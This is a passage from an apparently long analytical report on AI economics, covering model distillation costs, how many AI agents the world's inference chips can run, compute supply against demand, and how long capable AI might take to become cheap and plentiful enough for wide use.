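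The teacher can also be the student itself with more compute. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, as Ord explains in his February 2025 essay for Forethought. Its neural network looks at a position and estimates how likely each move is to be the best and who will win. The training then repeats a cycle:

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, calling the network thousands of times.
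2. The search finds better moves than the network would have picked alone. This step is called amplification.
3. DeepMind trains the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the winner of each game. This is the distillation step.
4. The improved network guides the next search, which is now stronger as well.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network could no longer get better at predicting the search, and progress stopped. By then the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

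DeepMind paid for the training searches once, and afterwards the network could play at a professional's level with a single calculation per move. But superhuman play still needed a search before every move. The gap between an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1. Even after 29 million training games, only part of the cost had moved from use into training.

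Ord suggests doing the same with a language model. A developer would let the model reason at length, train a successor to give the same final answers without writing out the reasoning, and repeat. Unlike the R1 students, the successor would use fewer tokens per task. Suppose one round cuts a task from 10,000 tokens to 1,000 and requires 10 million examples of 10,000 tokens each. Generating the examples would take 100 billion tokens, and the successor would save that many after about 11 million tasks.

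Nobody knows how far this would go. Most written work can't be scored as definitively as a game of Go, and Ord lists several ways the process could stall. For example, each successor might need many more parameters than the last. DeepSeek tried a method close to AlphaGo Zero's, searching over partial answers and repeatedly training on the results, but gave up because there were far more possible continuations than in a board game and it was hard to train a model to judge unfinished answers. DeepSeek cautions that its failure doesn't prove the method can't work. Reinforcement learning has a similar but milder effect, as it did for the chess models described earlier.

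### When distillation pays for itself

A firm should compare the one-off cost with the saving on each task:

tasks to break even = one-off cost ÷ (teacher's cost per completed task − student's cost per completed task)

The one-off cost covers generating the data and training the student. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about $0.52 per trajectory for an earlier method that used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the teacher, so 10,000 trajectories would cost about $5,200. Raoof and colleagues used 160 chip-hours to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, which costs $480 at $3 an hour. The total is about $5,680.

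Suppose the teacher costs 52 cents per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while the student costs 5 cents and succeeds 50% of the time. Which model costs less per success then depends on the cost of checking each attempt.

| Cost of checking an attempt | Teacher, per completed task | Student, per completed task | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (automatic tests) | $0.87 | $0.10 | 7,400 |
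| $1 | $2.53 | $2.10 | 13,100 |
| $10 | $17.53 | $20.10 | never |

In the last row the student is more expensive, because a person has to look at more failures. Distillation suits work that a computer can check or that the student does almost as reliably as the teacher.

The one-off cost also includes staff time. Two weeks' pay for a US software engineer on the median wage is $5,320, which nearly doubles the total and raises the first two break-even points to about 14,300 and 25,400 tasks. A firm with 1,000 tasks a month would need more than a year to reach the lower one. If prices fall fivefold a year, the firm could by then buy a model that does the teacher's work for less than a fifth of the original price.

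Newer methods are cheaper. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues trained SERA, a 32-billion-parameter coding agent, for about $2,000 including data, and it solved 49.5% to 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified depending on how much text it could keep in view. They saved money by having the teacher solve each task twice and keeping the second solution if enough of its lines matched the first, rather than running tests. They estimate that reinforcement learning would cost 26 times as much for the same performance.

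The one-off cost of generating the training data hardly matters to a large developer. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of 2024 maths contests. At that length, 800,000 samples come to about 7 billion tokens, which would cost about $15,500 at $2.20 per million. Even if DeepSeek had discarded nine out of ten attempts, the data would have cost about $155,000.

### What the student loses

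The gains from distillation can be narrow. DeepSeek's smallest student model beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points on the maths exam but lost by 16 points on both the science questions and the programming test. A firm that chose it on the maths score alone would have the wrong model for most other work.

Agents also improve mainly on what they practise. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 ways of producing training tasks. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on bug-fixing tasks scored 32% on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified and 6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The same student trained on questions from a computer-help forum scored 13% and 11%.

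Small models are weakest on long tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores of 13.0% for a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, 20.2% for 14 billion and 27.4% for 32 billion. In the comparison of four teachers, the best student scored 20.6%, about half the score of its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. If a model can't recover from mistakes, getting each step right 98% of the time instead of 99% cuts its success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 13%.

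The teacher's ability also roughly limits the student's. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues report that students sometimes slightly exceed their teachers, mostly when specialised in a single codebase, which took about 8,000 trajectories and $1,300. The most capable model in the world has no stronger teacher, so its developer has to improve it in other ways, such as reinforcement learning.

### Hidden reasoning and terms of use

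Distilling someone else's model requires its output. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, so a competitor can copy only the answers and any summaries that come with them. This protects a maths model better than an agent, because customers have to see the commands an agent runs on their computers, and those commands are much of what a student model learns from.

The big American developers' terms of use generally forbid customers to train competing models on the output, but in 2026 leading laboratories complained that rivals were doing so. The practice is hard to detect because a data set the size of the one behind the R1 students would require requests equal to about 0.02% of the messages ChatGPT probably handled in a day in 2025, and a rival could spread them over many accounts.

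Many developers can distil a model without breaking any rules, because strong models with public weights make good teachers and their licences often permit it. Nvidia, for example, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to create some of the training tasks for its own model, and a variant of DeepSeek-V3.2 to write mathematical proofs, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

### How quickly others catch up

In May 2026, Epoch AI put models with public weights about four months behind the best models. Distillation is fast enough to explain a lag that short, since s1's fine-tuning took less than half an hour. But R1 also appeared about four months after OpenAI announced o1, and it scored 79.8% on the AIME to o1's 79.2%. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, and can't have copied o1's reasoning directly because OpenAI had hidden it. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter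 Qwen maths model that Alibaba had released before o1 existed, and the resulting model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. Knowing that a method works and having the compute to try it can apparently be enough to catch up.

The lag may also look shorter than it is, because distilled models do better on benchmarks than on other work. A model with public weights can cost as much to run as the model it matches.

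Another measure, the rate of catch-up, is how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The older estimate, for pre-training alone, is about threefold a year. Ord's essay cites a fourfold yearly fall in the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, including the effect of cheaper chips. Comparisons of models from 2023 to 2025 that also count post-training give roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but the results for individual capability levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold. These comparisons are only as reliable as the estimates of each model's training compute, a figure many developers don't publish. They also include gains that newer models get from reasoning longer, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

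Nobody has isolated how much catch-up comes from distillation. It could be a large share if SERA's 26-fold saving over reinforcement learning is typical. But the usual estimates of a student's training compute leave out the compute used to train its teacher. The seven chip-hours used to train s1 don't include training Gemini, or pre-training the Qwen model that Muennighoff and colleagues started from. The higher rates therefore apply to followers once a strong model exists, and a developer trying to build the first human-level system can't count on them.

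## Counting how many AI workers the chips can run

Distillation lets the same chips run more AI workers, but the number of chips is still limited. Dividing the world's total FLOP/s by the FLOP per token gives a poor estimate of how many workers those chips can run, because an agent that has been working for hours depends more on a chip's memory than on its arithmetic speed.

### How chips serve a model

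A model handles each request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store some numbers for each one, known as the KV cache, so they don't have to process the input again for every token the model writes. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips read the model's weights and the whole KV cache from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to them.

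Arithmetic speed limits prefill because the chips do a lot of arithmetic each time they read the weights. During decode, the chips process only one token per user per read, so they spend most of that time waiting for memory.

Chips decode much more efficiently when they serve many users together, because they read the weights once and use them to write a token for every user in the batch. But each user's stored context is different, so the chips have to read it separately.

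Operators also overlap the two stages. While one batch waits for memory during decode, the idle arithmetic units can start on the next batch's input. The time per batch is then roughly the total time spent on arithmetic or on reading memory, whichever is longer.

### Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6

In May 2026, Epoch AI used this method to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It assumed that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 were installed in racks of 72 and running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. There were 3.4 million of these Blackwell-generation chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute.

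Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A GB200 rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds, and reading them 1,000 times for a 1,000-token answer takes 868. If each user sends 8,000 input tokens, every user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of reading stored context and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic over the whole answer. Prefill accounts for 1 of those 1.5 milliseconds. In milliseconds, the calculation is:

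memory time = 869 + 0.5 × users

arithmetic time = 1.5 × users

The rack's output is 1,000 tokens per user, divided by the longer of the two times.

| Users in the batch | Memory time | Arithmetic time | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 ms | 1.5 ms | 1,150 |
| 100 | 919 ms | 150 ms | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,869 ms | 3,000 ms | 667,000 |

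Going from one user to 869 raises the rack's output 580-fold. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and extra users only slow everyone down.

These are ideal figures. Epoch AI compared its method with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a model that appears to have the same design, and found that the method overestimated real output by a factor of five on average, though by less in the runs with the highest output. It then fitted three corrections to the test results, which assume that the chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and that each step takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The 30% figure also accounts for the time the chips spend sending data to one another.

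At 65% of peak speed, the arithmetic for each user takes 2.3 milliseconds instead of 1.5, which limits a rack to about 430,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI's full calculation, which also includes speculative decoding, gives about 400,000. The table shows its results for all the Blackwell chips at three input lengths, each with 1,000 output tokens. The last two columns show the output divided by Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed and by the number of tokens GPT-5 used on METR's tasks. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so GPT-5's token use is a reasonable guide to Kimi's.

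| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Workers at human thinking speed | Workers at GPT-5's token use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2.4 billion | 72 to 720 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 720 million | 22 to 220 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 60 million | 2 to 18 million |

These are workers active at the same moment, and running them would leave no Blackwell chips for training or research.

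### Why long contexts are expensive

Between the first and last rows of the table, the input gets 16 times longer and the chips' output falls 40-fold, partly because they have to process 128,000 input tokens to write 1,000. The arithmetic per token also grows with length, because the model compares each token with the ones before it. Counting both input and output, the chips process about 180 billion tokens a second with short requests and only 65 billion with long ones.

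Agents mostly reread text they have already processed, but Epoch AI assumed that the chips process each request's input from scratch. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from stored prompts. One consultancy found that 96% of its own agents' input was earlier conversation. For the same reason, SemiAnalysis switched one of its chip tests from single requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens to recorded coding-agent traffic.

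Reusing the stored context avoids most of the prefill arithmetic, so 500 million tokens a second is probably too low for agents that do this. But the context still takes up memory, and the chips have to read it for every new token. Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes per token, which is unusually little. At that size, a context of 262,000 tokens takes 9.2 gigabytes, and a GB200 rack can hold about 1,400 such contexts alongside the weights.

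A rack full of contexts also runs slowly. Reading all 13.4 terabytes of its memory takes 23 milliseconds at its rated speed. If it does this at every step, each agent gets at most 43 tokens a second, or 13 at the 30% of rated speed that Epoch AI measured. Speculative decoding can raise the 13 to about 39, slightly above the 35 that Epoch AI treats as the minimum acceptable speed. A GB300 rack has 50% more memory but reads it no faster, so it can hold more agents but runs each one more slowly when full.

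In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares chips on this kind of work. It assumes a stored context of 262,000 tokens and about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article. One GB300 does eight times as much of this work as an H200, a much larger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic. Counting chips in H100-equivalents, which compares their arithmetic, therefore underestimates how many agents newer chips can run. The index is also inexact, since a GB300 running the newer Kimi K3 reached only about half the output Epoch AI had calculated.

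### How many agents could run at once

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Epoch AI based the estimate on HBM supply, tests of how fast chips serve models, and the cost of an hour of agent work.

A rough calculation from memory speed gives a similar figure for open models. An agent that runs Kimi K2.6 with 262,000 stored tokens and writes 35 tokens a second has to read 9.2 gigabytes from memory for each token, or about 320 gigabytes a second. If the chips reach 30% of their rated memory speed, that takes 1.1 terabytes a second of rated speed, which speculative decoding reduces to about 0.36. In March 2026, Epoch AI put the combined memory speed of the world's AI chips at 70 million terabytes a second,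 growing 4.1-fold a year. That was enough for about 200 million such agents, and would be enough for about 2.3 billion by the end of 2027 if the growth continued at the same rate.

Epoch AI's count for frontier models is 13 to 70 times lower. Larger models probably explain some of the difference. GPT-5.5's price per output token was 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6, although part of this was OpenAI's profit margin.

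One agent may also do more or less work than one person. At 35 tokens a second, an agent writes 126,000 tokens an hour. At GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks, it would do the work of between 0.13 and 1.3 people, so 33 to 171 million agents would do the work of 4 to 220 million people at any moment. Running them around the clock would match the work of 4.2 times as many full-time employees.

### A million fast copies at one company

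*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes what might happen if AI takes over AI research. Its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many AI researchers the leading company could run in late 2027. In this forecast, the company has about 15 million H100-equivalents and uses 6% of them to run AI researchers. The summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, while the detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each, or 258 million in total. That is about as many as 31 million people would produce at Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed.

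The company could choose to run fewer copies at a higher speed, but it would lose a lot of output. Dean works through an example with 1,000 specialised inference chips and a model with 10 trillion parameters:

| Setup | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per chip, 440 users each | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| One model across ten chips, 10 users each | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

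Making each copy 30 times faster reduces the total output by a factor of 15, because far fewer users share each reading of the weights. The fast setup makes sense for research in which each step depends on the last, but the slow setup gets much more done when the company can divide the work among many copies.

The forecast depends on the company designing its own inference chip with 200 times the memory speed of an H100, and on its models shrinking from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. None of this had happened when Dean wrote it. He also assumes an average context of 20,000 tokens, one-thirteenth the length of the one in Epoch AI's index. But he allows 25 gigabytes for each context, whereas Kimi K2.6 would store the same number of tokens in 0.7 gigabytes. Better compression could therefore make up for much longer contexts.

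Dean forecast that the world's total stock of chips would reach 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 100 million by the end of 2027. The 2025 figure was close to Epoch AI's January 2026 count of more than 15 million, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

### Who holds the chips

Any count that uses all the world's chips overstates how many AI workers employers could hire, because the companies that hold most of the chips use some themselves and rent out the rest. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

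Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably isn't used for frontier AI. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 11% of the world's 15 million. Google and Meta need a lot of chips for their recommendation systems, which choose what people see online. Dean estimated that in 2024 the two companies used about 30% of their AI compute to develop advanced AI.

The developers then divide their share between customers and their own work, as OpenAI did about evenly in 2025. Dean expected the leading company to move away from customers as its models became useful for research, though the percentages are guesses:

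| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% |

In late 2027, 13% of 15 million H100-equivalents would be about 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. In this forecast, experiments take more compute than the AI researchers because research also needs chips for testing ideas. More researchers would then produce more ideas than the company could test.

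### Supply against demand

Supply grows at different rates depending on what one measures:

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Peak arithmetic speed of all AI chips sold, 8-bit numbers | 2.6-fold |
| Output at a fixed model size and context length (May estimate) | 3.4-fold |
| Combined memory speed of all AI chips | 4.1-fold |
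| Capacity for agents with long stored contexts (November estimate) | 4.6-fold |
| Tokens processed, for Google and for all providers together | about 10-fold |

The 2.5-fold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The 4.6-fold rate is the growth from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Most of that growth came from Blackwell chips, which provided about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the peak arithmetic.

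Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing at a faster rate than these quarterly additions. Replacing an H200 with a GB300 multiplied capacity by eight, but Epoch AI calculates that moving from a GB300 to Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, multiplies it by only about 2.2.

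Demand is harder to measure. In its May article, Epoch AI cited an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, including input. With eight input tokens for each output token, that is about 560 million output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips could produce 36 times as many. If demand keeps growing 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the time until demand catches up is:

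years = log(supply ÷ demand) ÷ log(demand growth ÷ supply growth)

This gives 3.3 years. If half the chips were used for research and the average model needed five times as much computation per token as Kimi K2.6, supply would fall to 3.6 times demand, and the time to 1.2 years.

For agents with long contexts, the shortage may come sooner. Epoch AI estimated that the 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers who use AI daily would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if they used it as heavily as Meta's employees do or Apple's may. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day. With 128,000-token inputs, the chips could produce only 500 million output tokens a second. Since that estimate, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has been doubling about every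 month, according to Epoch AI.

Demand for chips could be growing more slowly than the 10-fold rate, though. Rereading a stored prompt adds many tokens to the count but takes little computation, and customers may be moving to smaller models. The compute needed for a given task is also falling.

Goldman Sachs expects much slower growth, a 24-fold rise between 2026 and 2030 to about 120 quadrillion tokens a month, according to Business Today's *AI agents are coming for every day tasks*. Supply would easily keep up with that growth, which is 2.2-fold a year. But the forecast implies about 5 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, and Exponential View's estimate was already about 13 quadrillion. If token use grew 10-fold a year from that level, it would pass Goldman Sachs's 2030 figure in about a year.

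### What limits the number of chips

An AI chip needs processors cut from silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging, which joins the two closely enough to exchange data quickly. A shortage of any of these limits production. In 2025, Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit growth in chip production to about 1.65-fold a year through 2027. Wafers were less of a problem, because in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027.

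By late 2026, memory appears to be the chip component in shortest supply. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63%, though newer chips also carry more of it. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron, one of the three main makers of HBM, expects memory shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028. A new chip factory can take about three years to build, so one started now would help little before the end of 2029.

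Electricity could also limit how many chips can run. The 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. Dean's 100 million would need about 62 gigawatts, even with more efficient chips. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so its owner can afford to pay much more for power. The difficulty is finding a site and connecting it before the chips arrive. Goldman Sachs lists electricity, land and memory among the possible constraints.

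Money could also run short. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year and that building computing capacity faster would require dramatic economic changes.

### How a shortage changes prices

When customers want more tokens than the chips can produce, developers can raise prices until some customers stop buying. An employer who would otherwise pay the median US software engineer's $66.50 an hour could pay almost that much for an AI worker whose chips cost $10 an hour. The difference goes to the developer, the cloud company or the chip maker, and the employer saves little.

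Developers can also ration use without changing the price. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times. Epoch expects a shortage to raise the price of tokens from the largest models, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Those smaller models should soon match today's best, so the price of a given level of capability could continue to fall. Firms that need the newest models would pay most of the cost of the shortage.

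### When hardware is the limit

Employers may not use AI for a job because it can't do the work, because it costs too much, or because there aren't enough chips to run it. Which limit applies depends largely on how many chips one AI worker needs. Suppose an AI system can do the work of the world's 30 million software engineers, who are each paid $66.50 an hour, and half of the 15 million H100-equivalents are available to run it. The table assumes that the chips rent for $3 an hour, reach 30% of peak speed and run all week.

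| H100s per worker at peak | Cost per hour | Full-time engineers the chips could match | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | 95,000 | Price |
| 10 | $100 | 950,000 | Price |
| 1 | $10 | 9.5 million | Hardware |
| 0.1 | $1 | 95 million | Neither |

If an AI worker needs more than about 6.7 H100s, it costs more than the human engineer, and few employers would want it even if chips were available. If it needs less than about 0.3 H100s, there are enough chips to run one for every engineer in the world. Between those values, employers would hire more AI workers than the chips can run. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, one H100, is within this range, while GPT-5 on METR's tasks is below it.

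The range depends on the assumptions. Many engineers outside the United States earn much less than $66.50 an hour, and at $20 an hour price becomes the limit at two H100s per worker instead of 6.7. Other jobs would also compete for the same chips, so hardware could be the limit even for a worker that needs much less than 0.3 H100s. An estimate based on FLOP/s alone may put an agent with a long context in the wrong row.

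Prices and usage can help show which limit applies. If hardware is the limit, developers charge far more than it costs to run the chips, customers run into usage caps, and rents rise even for older chips. If price is the limit, developers have spare capacity, and a price cut brings in many new customers. If ability is the limit, neither more chips nor lower prices help much. With more chips, for example, Epoch AI could only have run more copies of the models that failed its November test.

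## Calculating the delay between arrival and wide use

Once a system can do a job, however expensive it is, employers still have to wait until it costs no more than a person and until there are enough chips to run it. Wide use begins when the longer of these two waits ends. Neither wait has started for Epoch AI's own office tasks, because no model met the standard for employees in Hong's November test.

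### Years until the price matches a wage

If the price of a task falls by the same factor every year, the cost ratio (the AI's cost divided by the person's) falls by that factor too. It reaches 1 after:

years = log(starting cost ratio) ÷ log(yearly price fall)

| Starting cost ratio | Price falls 5-fold a year | Price falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |

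Because of the logarithm, making the system ten times more expensive adds a fixed amount of time, 1.4 years at the fivefold rate.

Epoch AI gives the example of the first AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the same work costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The wait depends on what people would charge for the same work. If a contractor would do it for $10,000, the AI starts out five times as expensive and matches the contractor's price in about eight months. If the contractor would charge $100,000, the AI is cheaper from the first day.

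The formula is too optimistic when attempts fail or a person has to check the results. A corrected version is:

years = log(cost of one attempt ÷ (success rate × person's cost − cost of checking)) ÷ log(yearly price fall)

In the earlier example, an employee does a task for $60, while the AI succeeds half the time and needs $10 of checking per attempt. The AI breaks even when its running cost falls to $20 per attempt. If that cost starts at $600, ten times the employee's, reaching $20 takes 2.1 years at the fivefold annual rate, compared with 1.4 years to reach $60. If checking costs $30 or more per attempt, the AI never breaks even.

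Employers may also wait longer than they have to. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why a customer should adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one will arrive within weeks or months. If employers switch only when the AI costs half as much as a person, the wait grows by about five months at the fivefold rate. If they wait until it costs a tenth as much, the wait grows by 1.4 years.

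### Years until enough copies can run

The number of AI workers the chips can run grows for two reasons. The chips' total capacity increases, and each task comes to need less compute. The wait is:

years = log(workers needed ÷ workers at arrival) ÷ log(capacity growth × fall in compute per task)

Suppose the chips can run 1 million human-equivalent workers when the system arrives, and wide use means running 100 million at once. For scale, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) says that tens to hundreds of millions of agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers combined.

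If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated in May, and the compute per task stays the same, the wait is about 3.8 years. If compute per task also falls fivefold a year, the number of workers grows 17-fold a year and the wait is 1.6 years.

Other growth rates give delays of 3.0 to 5.0 years. Epoch AI finds that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which gives 3.9 years with constant compute per task. Li measures capacity for agents with long contexts in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and that rate gives 3.0 years. Epoch AI also estimates that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If total capacity grew only that fast, the delay would be 5.0 years.

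A forecaster also has to say whether 100 million means AI workers running at once or full-time employees replaced. An AI worker that runs all week does the work of 4.2 full-time employees, so about 24 million AI workers could match 100 million employees. Starting from 1 million AI workers, reaching 24 million takes 2.6 years, instead of the 3.8 years needed to reach 100 million.

### Counting better chips twice

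A forecaster can easily get the 1.6-year result by mistakenly using the fivefold annual fall in prices as the fall in compute per task in the capacity formula. This counts better chips twice, because they cause part of the price fall and are already included in the 3.4-fold growth in capacity. If a new chip does twice the arithmetic for the same rent, it has twice the capacity and halves the price of a task. The chip can then run twice as many workers, but the mistaken calculation would give four times as many.

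To avoid this, the forecaster has to remove the effect of cheaper chips from the fall in price. If rent per FLOP falls 1.5-fold a year and sellers' markups stay the same, a fivefold fall in price means compute per task falls 3.3-fold. The number of workers then grows about 11-fold a year instead of 17-fold, and going from 1 million to 100 million takes 1.9 years. If markups also shrink 1.3-fold a year, compute per task falls only about 2.6-fold and the wait is 2.1 years. The price formula doesn't need this correction, because buyers benefit from a lower price whatever its cause.

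The same double counting can happen within the capacity estimate. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 2.2-fold gain for Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Multiplying the 3.4-fold growth by that gain would shorten the 3.8-year wait to 2.3 years, but the 3.4 already includes better chips as well as more of them. Multiplying the growth in arithmetic speed by the growth in memory speed would also be a mistake, because Epoch AI expects the slower of the two to determine long-run growth.

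### Three systems on the same chips

The starting price and the starting number of workers depend on each other. A system that costs ten times as much because it uses ten times the compute can run only a tenth as many copies on the same chips. The three cases below therefore use the same hardware, and every input is an assumption:

| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Person's pay | $66.50 an hour, constant | Median US software engineer |
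| Chips available at arrival | 7.5 million H100-equivalents | Half the world's total in January 2026 |
| Chip rent | $3 per H100-hour | Late 2026 prices |
| Capacity growth | 3.4-fold a year | Epoch AI's May estimate |
| Price fall | 5-fold a year | Middle value for a new capability |
| Part of it from cheaper chips | 1.5-fold a year | Trend from 1940 to 2001 |
| Workers needed | 100 million at once | Chosen for illustration |

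Each system's price is the rent for its chips, with no markup. The cheap system uses 7.5 H100s per worker, so it costs $22.50 an hour, about a third of the engineer's pay.

| | Cheap on arrival | Ten times the wage | A hundred times the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour at arrival | $22.50 | $665 | $6,650 |
| Workers the chips can run at arrival | 1 million | 34,000 | 3,400 |
| Price matches the wage | At once | After 1.4 years | After 2.9 years |
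| Workers the chips can run by then | 1 million | 1.1 million | 3.5 million |
| Chips can run 100 million workers | After 1.9 years | After 3.3 years | After 4.2 years |

If human-level AI is cheap on arrival, hardware is the limit for the first 1.9 years, and sellers could charge close to the human wage during the shortage. The first million AI workers would need 7.5 million H100s, which would cost about $200 billion a year to rent around the clock. That is about five times what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at almost $40 billion a year. Li and Bye warn that data-centre construction could delay bringing new chips online. A six-month delay to every shipment would push back the end of the shortage by about six months.

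If human-level AI starts at ten times the human wage, price is the limit for the first 1.4 years. Few employers would pay $665 an hour for work that a person does for $66.50, so it would matter little to most of them that the chips could run only 34,000 AI workers. By the time the price matches the wage, chips and software have improved enough to run 1.1 million. Hardware is then the limit for another 1.9 years.

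**A hundred times the wage.** Price limits wide use for the first 2.9 years, and hardware limits it for another 1.4. The hardware shortage is shorter than in the other two cases because capacity has been growing while the price falls. The price is also less likely to keep falling fivefold a year for this long. If the decline slows to threefold a year after the first two years, as the earlier forecast assumed, the price matches the wage after 3.3 years and there are enough chips to run 100 million workers after 4.8 years.

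The delay depends on how many workers count as wide use. If 1 million were enough, the cheap system would have no delay, and the other two would be delayed only until their prices fell.

### Which assumption changes the answer most

The next table starts from the system that costs ten times the wage and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Years until price matches wage | Years until 100 million workers can run |
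|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Price falls 13-fold a year | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Price falls 2.1-fold a year | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Starting cost equal to the wage | 0 | 2.3 |
| Starting cost 100 times the wage | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Capacity grows 4.6-fold a year | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| All 15 million H100-equivalents available | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Only 1.5 million available | 1.4 | 4.0 |
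| 10 million workers needed | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 1 billion workers needed | 1.4 | 4.2 |

The rate at which the price falls matters most in the table. It affects both waits because most of the fall comes from tasks needing less compute. Moving from the fastest rate to the slowest delays the date when the chips can run 100 million workers by 2.7 years, while switching between the two growth rates for capacity changes that date by less than a year. If the price doesn't fall at all, as on Zhu's measure of completed tasks, the system never becomes affordable.

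The number of chips matters less, but half the world's total is a generous assumption for one job. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute for all their work in 2025.

Before anyone has built the system, its starting cost is even more uncertain than how fast the price will fall. Carlsmith's range for the brain gives a cost of 10 cents to $1,000 an hour. At the low end, there would be no delay, because 7.5 million H100s could run 225 million workers. At the high end, it would take 1.7 years for the price to fall to the wage and 3.5 years before the chips could run 100 million workers. Once the system exists, anyone with access can measure its cost on the actual job, and the main uncertainty becomes how fast the price will fall.

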